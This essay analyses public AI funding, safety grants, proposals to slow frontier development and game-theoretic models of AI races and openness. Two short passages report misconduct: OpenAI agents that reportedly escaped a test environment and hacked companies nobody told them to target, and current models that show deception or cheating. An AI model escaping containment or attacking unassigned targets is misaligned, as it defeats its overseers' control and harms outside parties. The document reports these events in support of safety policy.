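In 2002 Nick Bostrom, whose later "open global investment" model would leave AGI to private companies, named this approach "differential technological development". Governments can rarely stop a technology for good, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine against an engineered virus, for example, is worth much more if it exists before the virus does. Bostrom argued that governments should slow technologies that could cause a catastrophe and speed up those that protect against it.

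Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues refined the idea in 2022 by distinguishing three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Alignment research, for instance, tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, for instance by repairing software before an AI system can attack it. Substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk. For example, a model that only predicts the properties of materials might replace a general-purpose agent in a chemistry laboratory.

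A simple calculation shows how the principle applies to grants. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in three years and reliable protection in five, leaving people exposed for 24 months. If a grant brings the protection forward by *a* months and the danger forward by *b* months, the exposure becomes 24 − *a* + *b* months. An alignment grant with *a* = 12 and *b* = 3 cuts it to 15 months. A grant for training a general-purpose model might teach researchers something about safety, but with *a* = 2 and *b* = 6 it would raise the exposure to 28 months.

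Nobody can estimate *a* and *b* with much confidence, so the principle is more useful for ruling out obvious mistakes than for ranking similar projects. Both numbers are close to zero if the grant only replaces work that companies were about to do.

### Which budget lines pass the test

Applied to a public AI budget, the principle leads to roughly the following choices, although its supporters would disagree about some of them.

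| Budget line | Fund it? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes | Methods and results, unless they would mainly make models more capable |
| Evaluation tools | Yes | Methods and most findings, but not hazardous test questions or working attacks |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Designs, so that outsiders can look for flaws, but not cryptographic keys |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Yes | Repairs and detection methods, with details of a flaw held back until users can fix it |
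| Narrow scientific models | Usually | Weights and data, unless the model could help someone design a weapon |
| General model training at the frontier | No, or only in a shared project | Research on safety, but not the weights |

Evaluation tools carry some risk, because developers can also use a good test of hacking ability as a training target. Secure hardware can have mixed effects too. Chips that report their location or provide proof of how they have been used would help states check compliance with an agreement to slow down, but chips that protect model weights from theft also help a company that is racing to keep its lead.

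Defences work no matter who builds the dangerous system. In its policy framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) calls for investment that would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". The economic case for public funding is also stronger for defences than for open models, because defences benefit people who pay nothing for them and their spillovers are less likely to be harmful.

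Much of the Genesis Mission would count as narrow science, including projects to find new materials or build nuclear plants faster. But narrow models can still be dangerous. For example, a system that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin even if it can't write code or answer questions about politics. The mission also funds AI agents that plan and run experiments, and these come closer to automating research in general.

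The last line of the table applies only to frontier models. Training a small, fully open model such as Apertus does little to bring AGI closer, and safety researchers need models whose internals they can examine. Someone who opposes public spending on AGI can therefore support public spending on open models that stay well behind the frontier.

### What governments spend on safety

Britain has one of the clearest examples of a public safety fund. The AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). More governments, companies and philanthropists then joined. The first round gave over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also provide computing time and help from the institute's own researchers. The institute's *The Alignment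 Project* also lists private investment for start-ups. The first-round total is less than twice what Arcee says it spent on all its 2025 models, and less than 1% of the sum announced for the Genesis Mission.

Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. Their contributions add to the public money, but a researcher hoping for another grant may hesitate to publish an embarrassing study of a sponsor's model. Start-ups that take the private investment will also want something to sell, so they may keep some of the resulting safety tools closed.

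The fund's future is uncertain. Ministers expected a second round when they announced the first grants in February 2026. The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it planned other academic grants. Safety research needs steadier support than this, since training a doctoral student takes three or four years.

Britain has spent more on testing and defence. Its October 2026 Budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These sums probably overlap. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*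 announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

Other public funders have made comparable commitments. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began by looking for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute.

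### "Pacing the Frontier"

More safety research helps less if capabilities advance even faster. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A few days later it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

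In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter's signatories wrote that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together. One week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

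*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, which makes it easy to sign. Governments could start funding one such tool straight away, a reliable way to check how another country is using its chips. It would benefit everybody, but no AI company has much reason to develop it for its rivals.

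### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. The plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

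Amodei also thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show researchers how a dangerous system might deceive them or cheat. Current models do show such behaviour, so one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, the value of a slowdown depends on how much safety research is done in the meantime, and public grants could pay for more of it.

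In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants Congress to impose.

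David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05% of its revenue, but would cost a company with $10 million in sales half of its revenue.

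Congress could deal with much of this by applying the law only to models above a high capability threshold. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, and exempting those models would leave that concern unaddressed. Public funding is another option. If a government institute did the testing, small companies would not have to pay for it, and a levy on the largest laboratories could keep taxpayers from subsidising those laboratories.

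Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, than on official approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both. Liability probably works for ordinary faults, but courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

Other critics share Amodei's fears but distrust him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety still pushes others to race. Both criticisms are reasons to pay for evaluators and safety researchers who do not depend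 on the laboratories. By early December Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals.

### Three models for a shared project

States could also try to end the race by building advanced AI together. Proposals for this usually start from an existing institution, and the choice of institution greatly affects who would hold the model weights.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the most popular model for a shared project. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires that results be "published or otherwise made generally available". In 1993 CERN put the software behind the World Wide Web in the public domain.

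People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In 2023 LAION, the non-profit behind openCLIP, petitioned for a publicly funded centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips to train open-source models. The centre would follow CERN's rule of publishing results, but it would also release the weights of increasingly capable models. Ursula von der Leyen has compared Europe's planned AI gigafactories to CERN, although they would mostly provide computing time to companies and researchers. The comparison with CERN is weakest on security, because particle collisions have little military value and AGI might have a great deal.

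In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it together, ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits fairly among themselves. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, while companies could keep building narrow models. The proposal does not address how to persuade states to accept the ban, which is the hardest part.

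In a 2025 report for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. They think it is a better model for AGI than CERN or the Manhattan Project, since people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Members invested according to how much they expected to use the network and received votes in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat began with a share of about 61%, so the United States kept most of the influence, while its partners got a share of the profits and some say over a system they couldn't have built alone.

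| Model | Members | Funding | Who would control the weights | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, as LAION proposed it | Governments that choose to join | Public contributions | Anyone could download them | Open by default |
| MAGIC | States that accept a ban on advanced AI elsewhere | Public contributions | The consortium alone | Closed, with benefits shared among members |
| AGI project modelled on Intelsat | The United States and allies first, then others | Investment by members, repaid from sales | Probably the joint organisation, as Intelsat owned its satellites | Not settled by the model, though selling access favours secrecy |

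Making a project international therefore doesn't determine whether it is open. A government that joins one would need to negotiate the publication rule separately.

States can also cooperate more cheaply by sharing safety research or standards. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers large computing resources and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. The compact would set common rules without moving model development elsewhere.

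### When safety research makes AI more capable

A method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful. The UK government said in its announcement of the Alignment Project that solving alignment would remove a lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and help Britain's competitive position. Wider adoption brings developers more revenue, which they can spend on the next model.

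Research on how models work can also directly improve their design. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo designed H3, an alternative to the standard language-model architecture that could generate text faster. A test based on Anthropic's work on "induction heads", mechanisms that let a model continue patterns it has already seen, helped them design it.

Supporters can accept both points, since the principle requires only that a project advance protection more than danger. But grant-makers then have a reason to prefer work with few commercial uses, such as tests for deception, over work that mainly makes products more obedient. They should also avoid funding safety research that companies would otherwise pay for themselves, because a laboratory could spend the money it saved on making its models more capable.

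### When a joint project adds to the race

A shared project might bring AGI sooner by pooling chips and researchers. Berg and Ho's estimates for a national programme suggest that pooling existing chips would account for about half of the time gained, and an alliance would have more chips to pool. The effect depends on whether the project replaces its members' laboratories or works alongside them. MAGIC would replace them, so it would face no competitive pressure to hurry as long as the ban held. An open CERN for AI without a ban would add another developer and share its results with all the others.

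An alliance can also provoke a rival one. The Soviet Union and its partners stayed out of Intelsat and founded their own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks were tolerable, but two blocs racing to AGI would recreate the problem on a larger scale. A project that includes China would avoid this, but its members would have to trust each other with their most sensitive work.

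### Whether restraint hands over the lead

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals will not do the same. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and the White House is wary of anything that might make American companies lose ground to Asian competitors, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could do that, because it is most of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models, and American companies would have to wait again with each new generation.

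The loss would probably be smaller than that comparison suggests. The wait applies to using a finished model for AI research, so a company could still sell the model and prepare its next training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and has paired the slowdown with export controls on chips to hold China back. But those controls would have to work well, and a law that bound only American companies would become harder to defend each time China narrowed the gap.

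The objection is much weaker against a choice about public spending. If Washington moved $1 billion from general model training to safety research, private American laboratories could still train whatever they liked. A country such as Britain or Canada, which has no lead in frontier models, has even less to lose. Redirecting the budget would amount to slowing down only where the state pays for much of the frontier work.

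## Does openness speed up the race or slow it down?

The case for a closed national programme depends partly on the idea that a secure lead leaves time for safety work. An open release can remove that lead, because laggards learn from it. But it also makes winning less valuable, so developers may hurry less. Several formal models compare the size of these two effects. Their results differ mainly because they use different assumptions about what developers share, how soon they share it and who else is racing.

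### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams that want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

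A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

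- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds safely with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth slightly less than *s* − *D*.

Overtaking gains the follower nothing if *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams with full information.

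Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If an open release halves the gap to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the release also halves enmity to 0.3, because the follower now expects to share the benefits, safety returns to 0.5.

Unless the leader is already completely safe, a release therefore reduces the danger only if it cuts enmity proportionally more than it cuts the gap. A release that closes the gap completely leaves the winner with no safety if any enmity remains. Only the gap between the first two teams matters here, so a public model well behind both, such as Apertus, leaves the danger unchanged.

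Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams and more information usually increase the danger. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
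| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the first two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room for precautions. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

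### What Bostrom expected in the short and long run

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and insights as promptly as they could. In the short run, existing techniques would spread faster, which Bostrom expected to do more good than harm. The effect would be small because so much was already public.

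Over a longer period, the effect of openness on the speed of progress depends on who becomes more open. A rule that made every developer publish would reduce the profit from new ideas, so companies might invest less in research. They would still have some reasons to invest, such as a brief head start, sales of related products and the need to recruit researchers who want to publish. They would also duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom could not say whether such a rule would speed up progress or slow it down.

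If a single developer opens up, its rivals keep most of their reasons to invest and can also use what it publishes. Bostrom thought this would probably speed up progress, especially if the work was theoretical or improved methods, and did not compete directly with a commercial product. Public funding is closer to this single-developer case, since a government that pays for an open model does not make OpenAI publish anything. Bostrom also cites an economic model in which free research displaces more private innovation than it contributes, so total innovation falls. Someone who fears a race to AGI might welcome that result.

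Bostrom's main long-run worry is that openness would make the race closer. A leader might need six months to build and test controls after finishing the rest of its system, or might have to accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower. It could do neither if a less careful rival was just behind. Closed models now lead the best open-weight model by about three months, so a leader that stopped for six months today could be overtaken even by open-weight developers.

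Openness would also change who could win. Suppose advanced AI requires three separate insights, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each, and so a 0.1% chance of finding all three. Ten researchers working together would have a 65% chance of finding each insight and a 28% chance of finding all three, according to a formula in Bostrom's notes, which makes them about 276 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the insights, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Open research therefore helps small groups when ideas are scarce. When computing power is scarce, it favours whoever owns the most chips, because everyone has the same algorithms.

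Bostrom saw two ways in which openness could make AI safer. First, outsiders could work on safety. They might help more there than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do but can easily fool themselves about how safe they are. Second, a firm commitment to share advanced AI would give the losers of the race less to fear. That would reduce enmity, the same change that restored safety in the worked example.

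However, these benefits are hard to combine with an option to close later. Bostrom points out that if a laboratory planned to publish its early work, when the information would spread anyway, and stop when the race became dangerous, rivals would have no reason to believe its promise to share. A government that funds open models "for now" would have the same problem.

### If every developer published everything at once

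Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that complete openness would slow the race to the pace the developers would choose together. This seems to contradict the result that a leader with no margin over its rivals takes no precautions.

Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each of several laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A laboratory that reaches the more advanced AI earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them.

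A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. If all the laboratories decided together, the reduction would have to be at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For a laboratory that races against others, it must be at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* because each laboratory counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds. The second is what it gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a racing laboratory demands a reduction 33 times as large as the industry would demand together.

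| Arrangement in Gan's main scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

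If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, they all advance together, so none can win the prize by going faster. Each laboratory's work also affects the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion. Each then has the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole, which leads to the pace in the last row.

The percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common limit reduces it to 3.8%.

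The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of sharing. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a release can bring teams level, but any of them can still win by cutting safety in the final stage. In Gan's race, the work done in the final stage is public too, so it gives no team an advantage.

Actual open-weight releases are much closer to the first kind. Developers release the weights after training has finished, usually without the full method, and keep their later research private. Gan names delays, private research and foreign rivals as the main ways reality departs from the ideal. With *κ* at 0.075, a three-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.25, so even a short delay restores some of the reward for speed. Secrecy is also most tempting when everyone else publishes, because a laboratory that withholds a discovery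 can use both that discovery and everything the others publish.

One publicly funded open laboratory would not create Gan's ideal either. Private companies could use its findings and keep their own secret, so they would still compete for the prize. If its releases enabled a fourth company to compete at the frontier, the table suggests the race would become shorter and more dangerous. To get the benefit, a government would need to make all the leading developers publish, and it would need similar commitments from other countries.

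### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

A developer can reveal how capable its systems are without releasing their weights. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that secrecy makes restraint harder.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and can restrain themselves without any outside rule when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

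In the restrained outcome, the follower always tries to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far beyond the threshold. A leader can therefore let its rival catch up without starting a sprint, provided that both have enough to lose. But if firms can hide new systems for some time, cheating becomes more attractive, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

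The disagreement comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge whether a gamble is worth taking. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that a one-off race leaves out how firms observe each other and coordinate over time. In its own analysis, firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and if they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to give up first. AI companies compete over many months and can change course, so models with repeated decisions fit them better. This favours publishing test results and the scale of training runs, which help a lagging company far less than model weights do.

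In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that open weights make independent security research cheaper, so they could help speed up safety research. However, Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed, and they find that racing remains possible even when progress is very fast.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in a race. The experiment paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied.

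The odds that a player chose unsafe development nearly doubled after the opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead. An open release could therefore make lagging developers more cautious by helping them catch up, but make the leader less cautious by shrinking its lead. The evidence is weak, though, because both findings came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. In the game, a setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

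### Which developers choose to open their models

The race models above take the degree of openness as given. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a developer would choose it. They assume that a developer's position in the race is the sum of its internal progress, the help it gets from outsiders if it opens its model, and what it learns from other developers' open models. They also assume that the winner takes everything, so each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival.

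A developer should therefore open its model if the outside help is worth more than the boost to its best rival. Suppose laboratories A, B and C have scores of 100, 90 and 60, and each would gain 5 points from outside contributors. If A opens its model, B gains 8 points from it and A's lead falls from 10 to 7, so A stays closed. If C opens its model, A gains only 1 point from it and C's gap to A falls from 40 to 36, so C opens. Laboratories that are behind have the most to gain from openness because the leaders have little to learn from them.

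The same rule applies to partial releases, such as weights without data. If developers can choose any degree of openness, there is always a stable outcome, in which nobody wants to change their choice. If they must be fully open or fully closed, everyone staying closed is sometimes stable. Checking for other stable outcomes is feasible with a few developers but can take an impractical amount of computing with many.

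Mladenovic and colleagues leave out safety and disaster, so their results explain which developers open their work but not whether openness makes a race more dangerous. They also assume that developers know how much each release would help everyone, and they measure the benefit to society by total scientific progress. If all the effects of a release are positive, total progress is greatest when everyone opens. The paper gives a condition under which self-interested choices maximise total progress, but A would satisfy it by staying closed, which contradicts the paper's definition of the total. Someone who wants to slow the race would consider some of that progress harmful.

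The model is more useful for predicting what a grant would change. A would need a subsidy worth more than 3 points to open its model, while C would have opened without one. A government that rewards openness could easily spend most of its money on laggards that would have released their models anyway. Persuading the leader to open its model would cost more and carry the greatest danger of closing the gap.

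Data on earlier releases fit this pattern. Habibi (2025) found in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that when a new model was 10 points better than the best open one on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to release models openly, probably because they could use outsiders' improvements in many of their own products.

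A public programme could also make existing developers less open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers an established developer that faces a new competitor. The developer first charges a high fee for a fully open model, then restricts access to make it harder for customers to switch. A state-funded model could provoke the same response, which would offset some of the openness the state had paid for.

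### Lower profits and cheaper catching up

An open AI model can shrink the prize for winning the race by giving customers a cheaper alternative, but most models of the race assume that the prize is fixed. The essay *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* considers one company that sells a closed model. Customers will pay only for the extra value of that model over the best open one.

Suppose a customer values the open model at $2 a day, the company's current model at $5 and a planned upgrade at $6. The company can charge $3 now and $4 after upgrading, so the upgrade brings in an extra $1. If the open model improves to $4, the company's revenue falls, but the upgrade still brings in an extra $1. If the open model improves to $5.50, the current model earns nothing and the upgraded one earns only $0.50, which halves the reward for upgrading. If the upgrade costs $0.70 per customer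 per day, the company will no longer go ahead.

The essay lists several things it leaves out, including the effect of open models on the cost of training closed ones, which could reverse the result. If the company's engineers learn enough from the open release to cut the cost of the upgrade to $0.40, the company will go ahead after all. Competition also complicates the result, since several closed companies may each hope to take the others' customers. Developers who want the prestige of having the best open model can also speed each other up, because each release makes the last one look old.

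Open models may also change the number of competitors. In a theoretical analysis, Habibi predicts that only larger firms will find it worthwhile to build new models when good open ones are available. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors would reduce the danger. But a small company could also become a competitor by building on a free open model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that openness will increase competition among businesses that build applications, but describes its effect on the number of model developers as uncertain.

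Open releases probably affect governments differently from companies. A government seeking military or diplomatic power loses little when AI prices fall, and it can use an open model to catch up. An open release could therefore slow a commercial race while making a contest between states closer. This is a particular problem for public funding, because the governments most worried about a race are the least likely to be deterred by lower profits.

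A state might still hurry less if it could not keep its lead. The essay *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that better security gives both sides more reason to race, because winning is worth less and losing is less frightening when rivals can easily steal the winner's weights. This counts against the secure national programme, although its supporters can reply that theft also gives dangerous systems to people who may take less care. An agreement to share weights could reduce the pressure in a similar way, but each state would have to believe that the winner would honour it.

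### Evidence from releases

These arguments lead to different predictions about how rivals respond to an open release. If the main effect is to lower profits, closed developers should cut prices and later spend less on new models. If the main effect is to make catching up cheaper, more developers should approach the frontier and launches should come sooner.

The evidence on prices supports the first step of the profit argument. Two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. One also found that the shares of open and closed models in a marketplace change with their relative prices and abilities, so customers do switch. Switching limits what closed developers can charge, but these findings do not show that closed developers train fewer models or wait longer between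 them.

Closed laboratories attracted most of the money invested in AI start-ups in early 2026, when cheap open models were already widely available. This suggests that investors still expected a large reward for leading the race. It does not refute the profit argument, because the laboratories might have raised even more without competition from open models.

Habibi compared language-model researchers' activity before and after Meta released LLaMA in 2023 and found a significant increase. Some of this research may have made models safer and some more capable. The increase supports Bostrom's expectation that one developer's openness speeds up the field, but it does not show how much sooner AGI might arrive.

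Björkegren looked for a reaction in financial markets from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on long-dated US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

Yields rose around open releases, possibly because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely or to make many businesses borrow for their own computing. Björkegren considers several explanations and cannot choose between them. Some tests also could not clearly separate this rise from the general trend in yields. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved in much the same way around open and closed releases, which gives no sign that forecasters thought open releases had a special effect on the race.

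The bond results depend on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves yields, which is a strong assumption because companies choose when to launch. It would be an even bigger problem in a study of rivals' behaviour, because a laboratory may bring a launch forward when it hears that a competitor is about to launch.

### When publicly funded openness would be safer

Whether a public release raises or lowers the danger depends on several conditions, some of which a funding agency could measure much better than others.

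| Condition | Danger is likely to fall if | Danger is likely to rise if | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leaders | The second-placed developer has little to learn from the release | The release brings it close to the leader | Dates on which developers reach the same test scores |
| Number of racers | Developers use the public model instead of building their own | New developers use it to reach the frontier | How many developers train frontier models, and with how much computing |
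| Completeness of sharing | All the leading developers publish at once | Only the funded laboratory publishes, or releases come late | Delays before publication, but not findings that companies hide |
| Enmity | Rivals trust a promise to share the benefits | The promise is one-sided or easy to withdraw | Only indirect signs, such as treaties and cross-shareholdings |
| Reward for leading | Profits fall by more than the cost of catching up | Catching up gets much cheaper, or states do not care about profit | Prices, and training budgets if companies disclose them |
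| Safety research | Outsiders improve safety faster than capability | They mainly build stronger systems | Repairs that developers adopt, and performance gains by people who alter the model |

The first condition is the most practical guide for a funder. An agency can estimate before a release whether the model would help the second-placed developer, and refuse to publish it if so. The agency could still release small fully open models, data sets and safety tools, which probably have little effect on the leaders. But to know how large the gap is, it would need access to the developers' unreleased systems, or at least to their test results.

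Reducing enmity could undo the harm from a smaller gap, but enmity is much harder to measure. An agency should therefore be cautious about releasing a frontier model in the hope that generosity will make rivals less hostile. It could negotiate the commitment to share benefits first, and publish the weights once it had some evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement.

Funders could also produce better evidence about how rivals respond. An agency might announce a three-month window for a release and pick the exact date at random. Economists could then compare rivals' prices and launches before and after that date without worrying that the agency had timed it to suit the market. The method would be less good at detecting changes in training budgets, which companies set many months ahead. An agency that released one model a year would need more than two decades to match the 23 open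 releases in Björkegren's sample, so several countries would have to run the test together.

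## What open and proprietary research have returned to the public

Advocates of open models say public money achieves more when everyone can use the results. AI models are too new to show the long-run effect, but economists have measured it in older fields. The closest case is the human genome, which a public project and a private company sequenced at about the same time under different rules.

### The genome race

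The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years and published an incomplete draft in February 2001. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera lost its control over each gene when the public project resequenced it, and the project had covered every gene by 2003.

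In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) examined whether Celera's terms had held back later work. The paper's simplest comparison is between 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 and 2,851 that the public project sequenced that year.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes | Celera shortfall after adjusting for earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 papers (15%) |
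| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points (35%) |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points (21%) |
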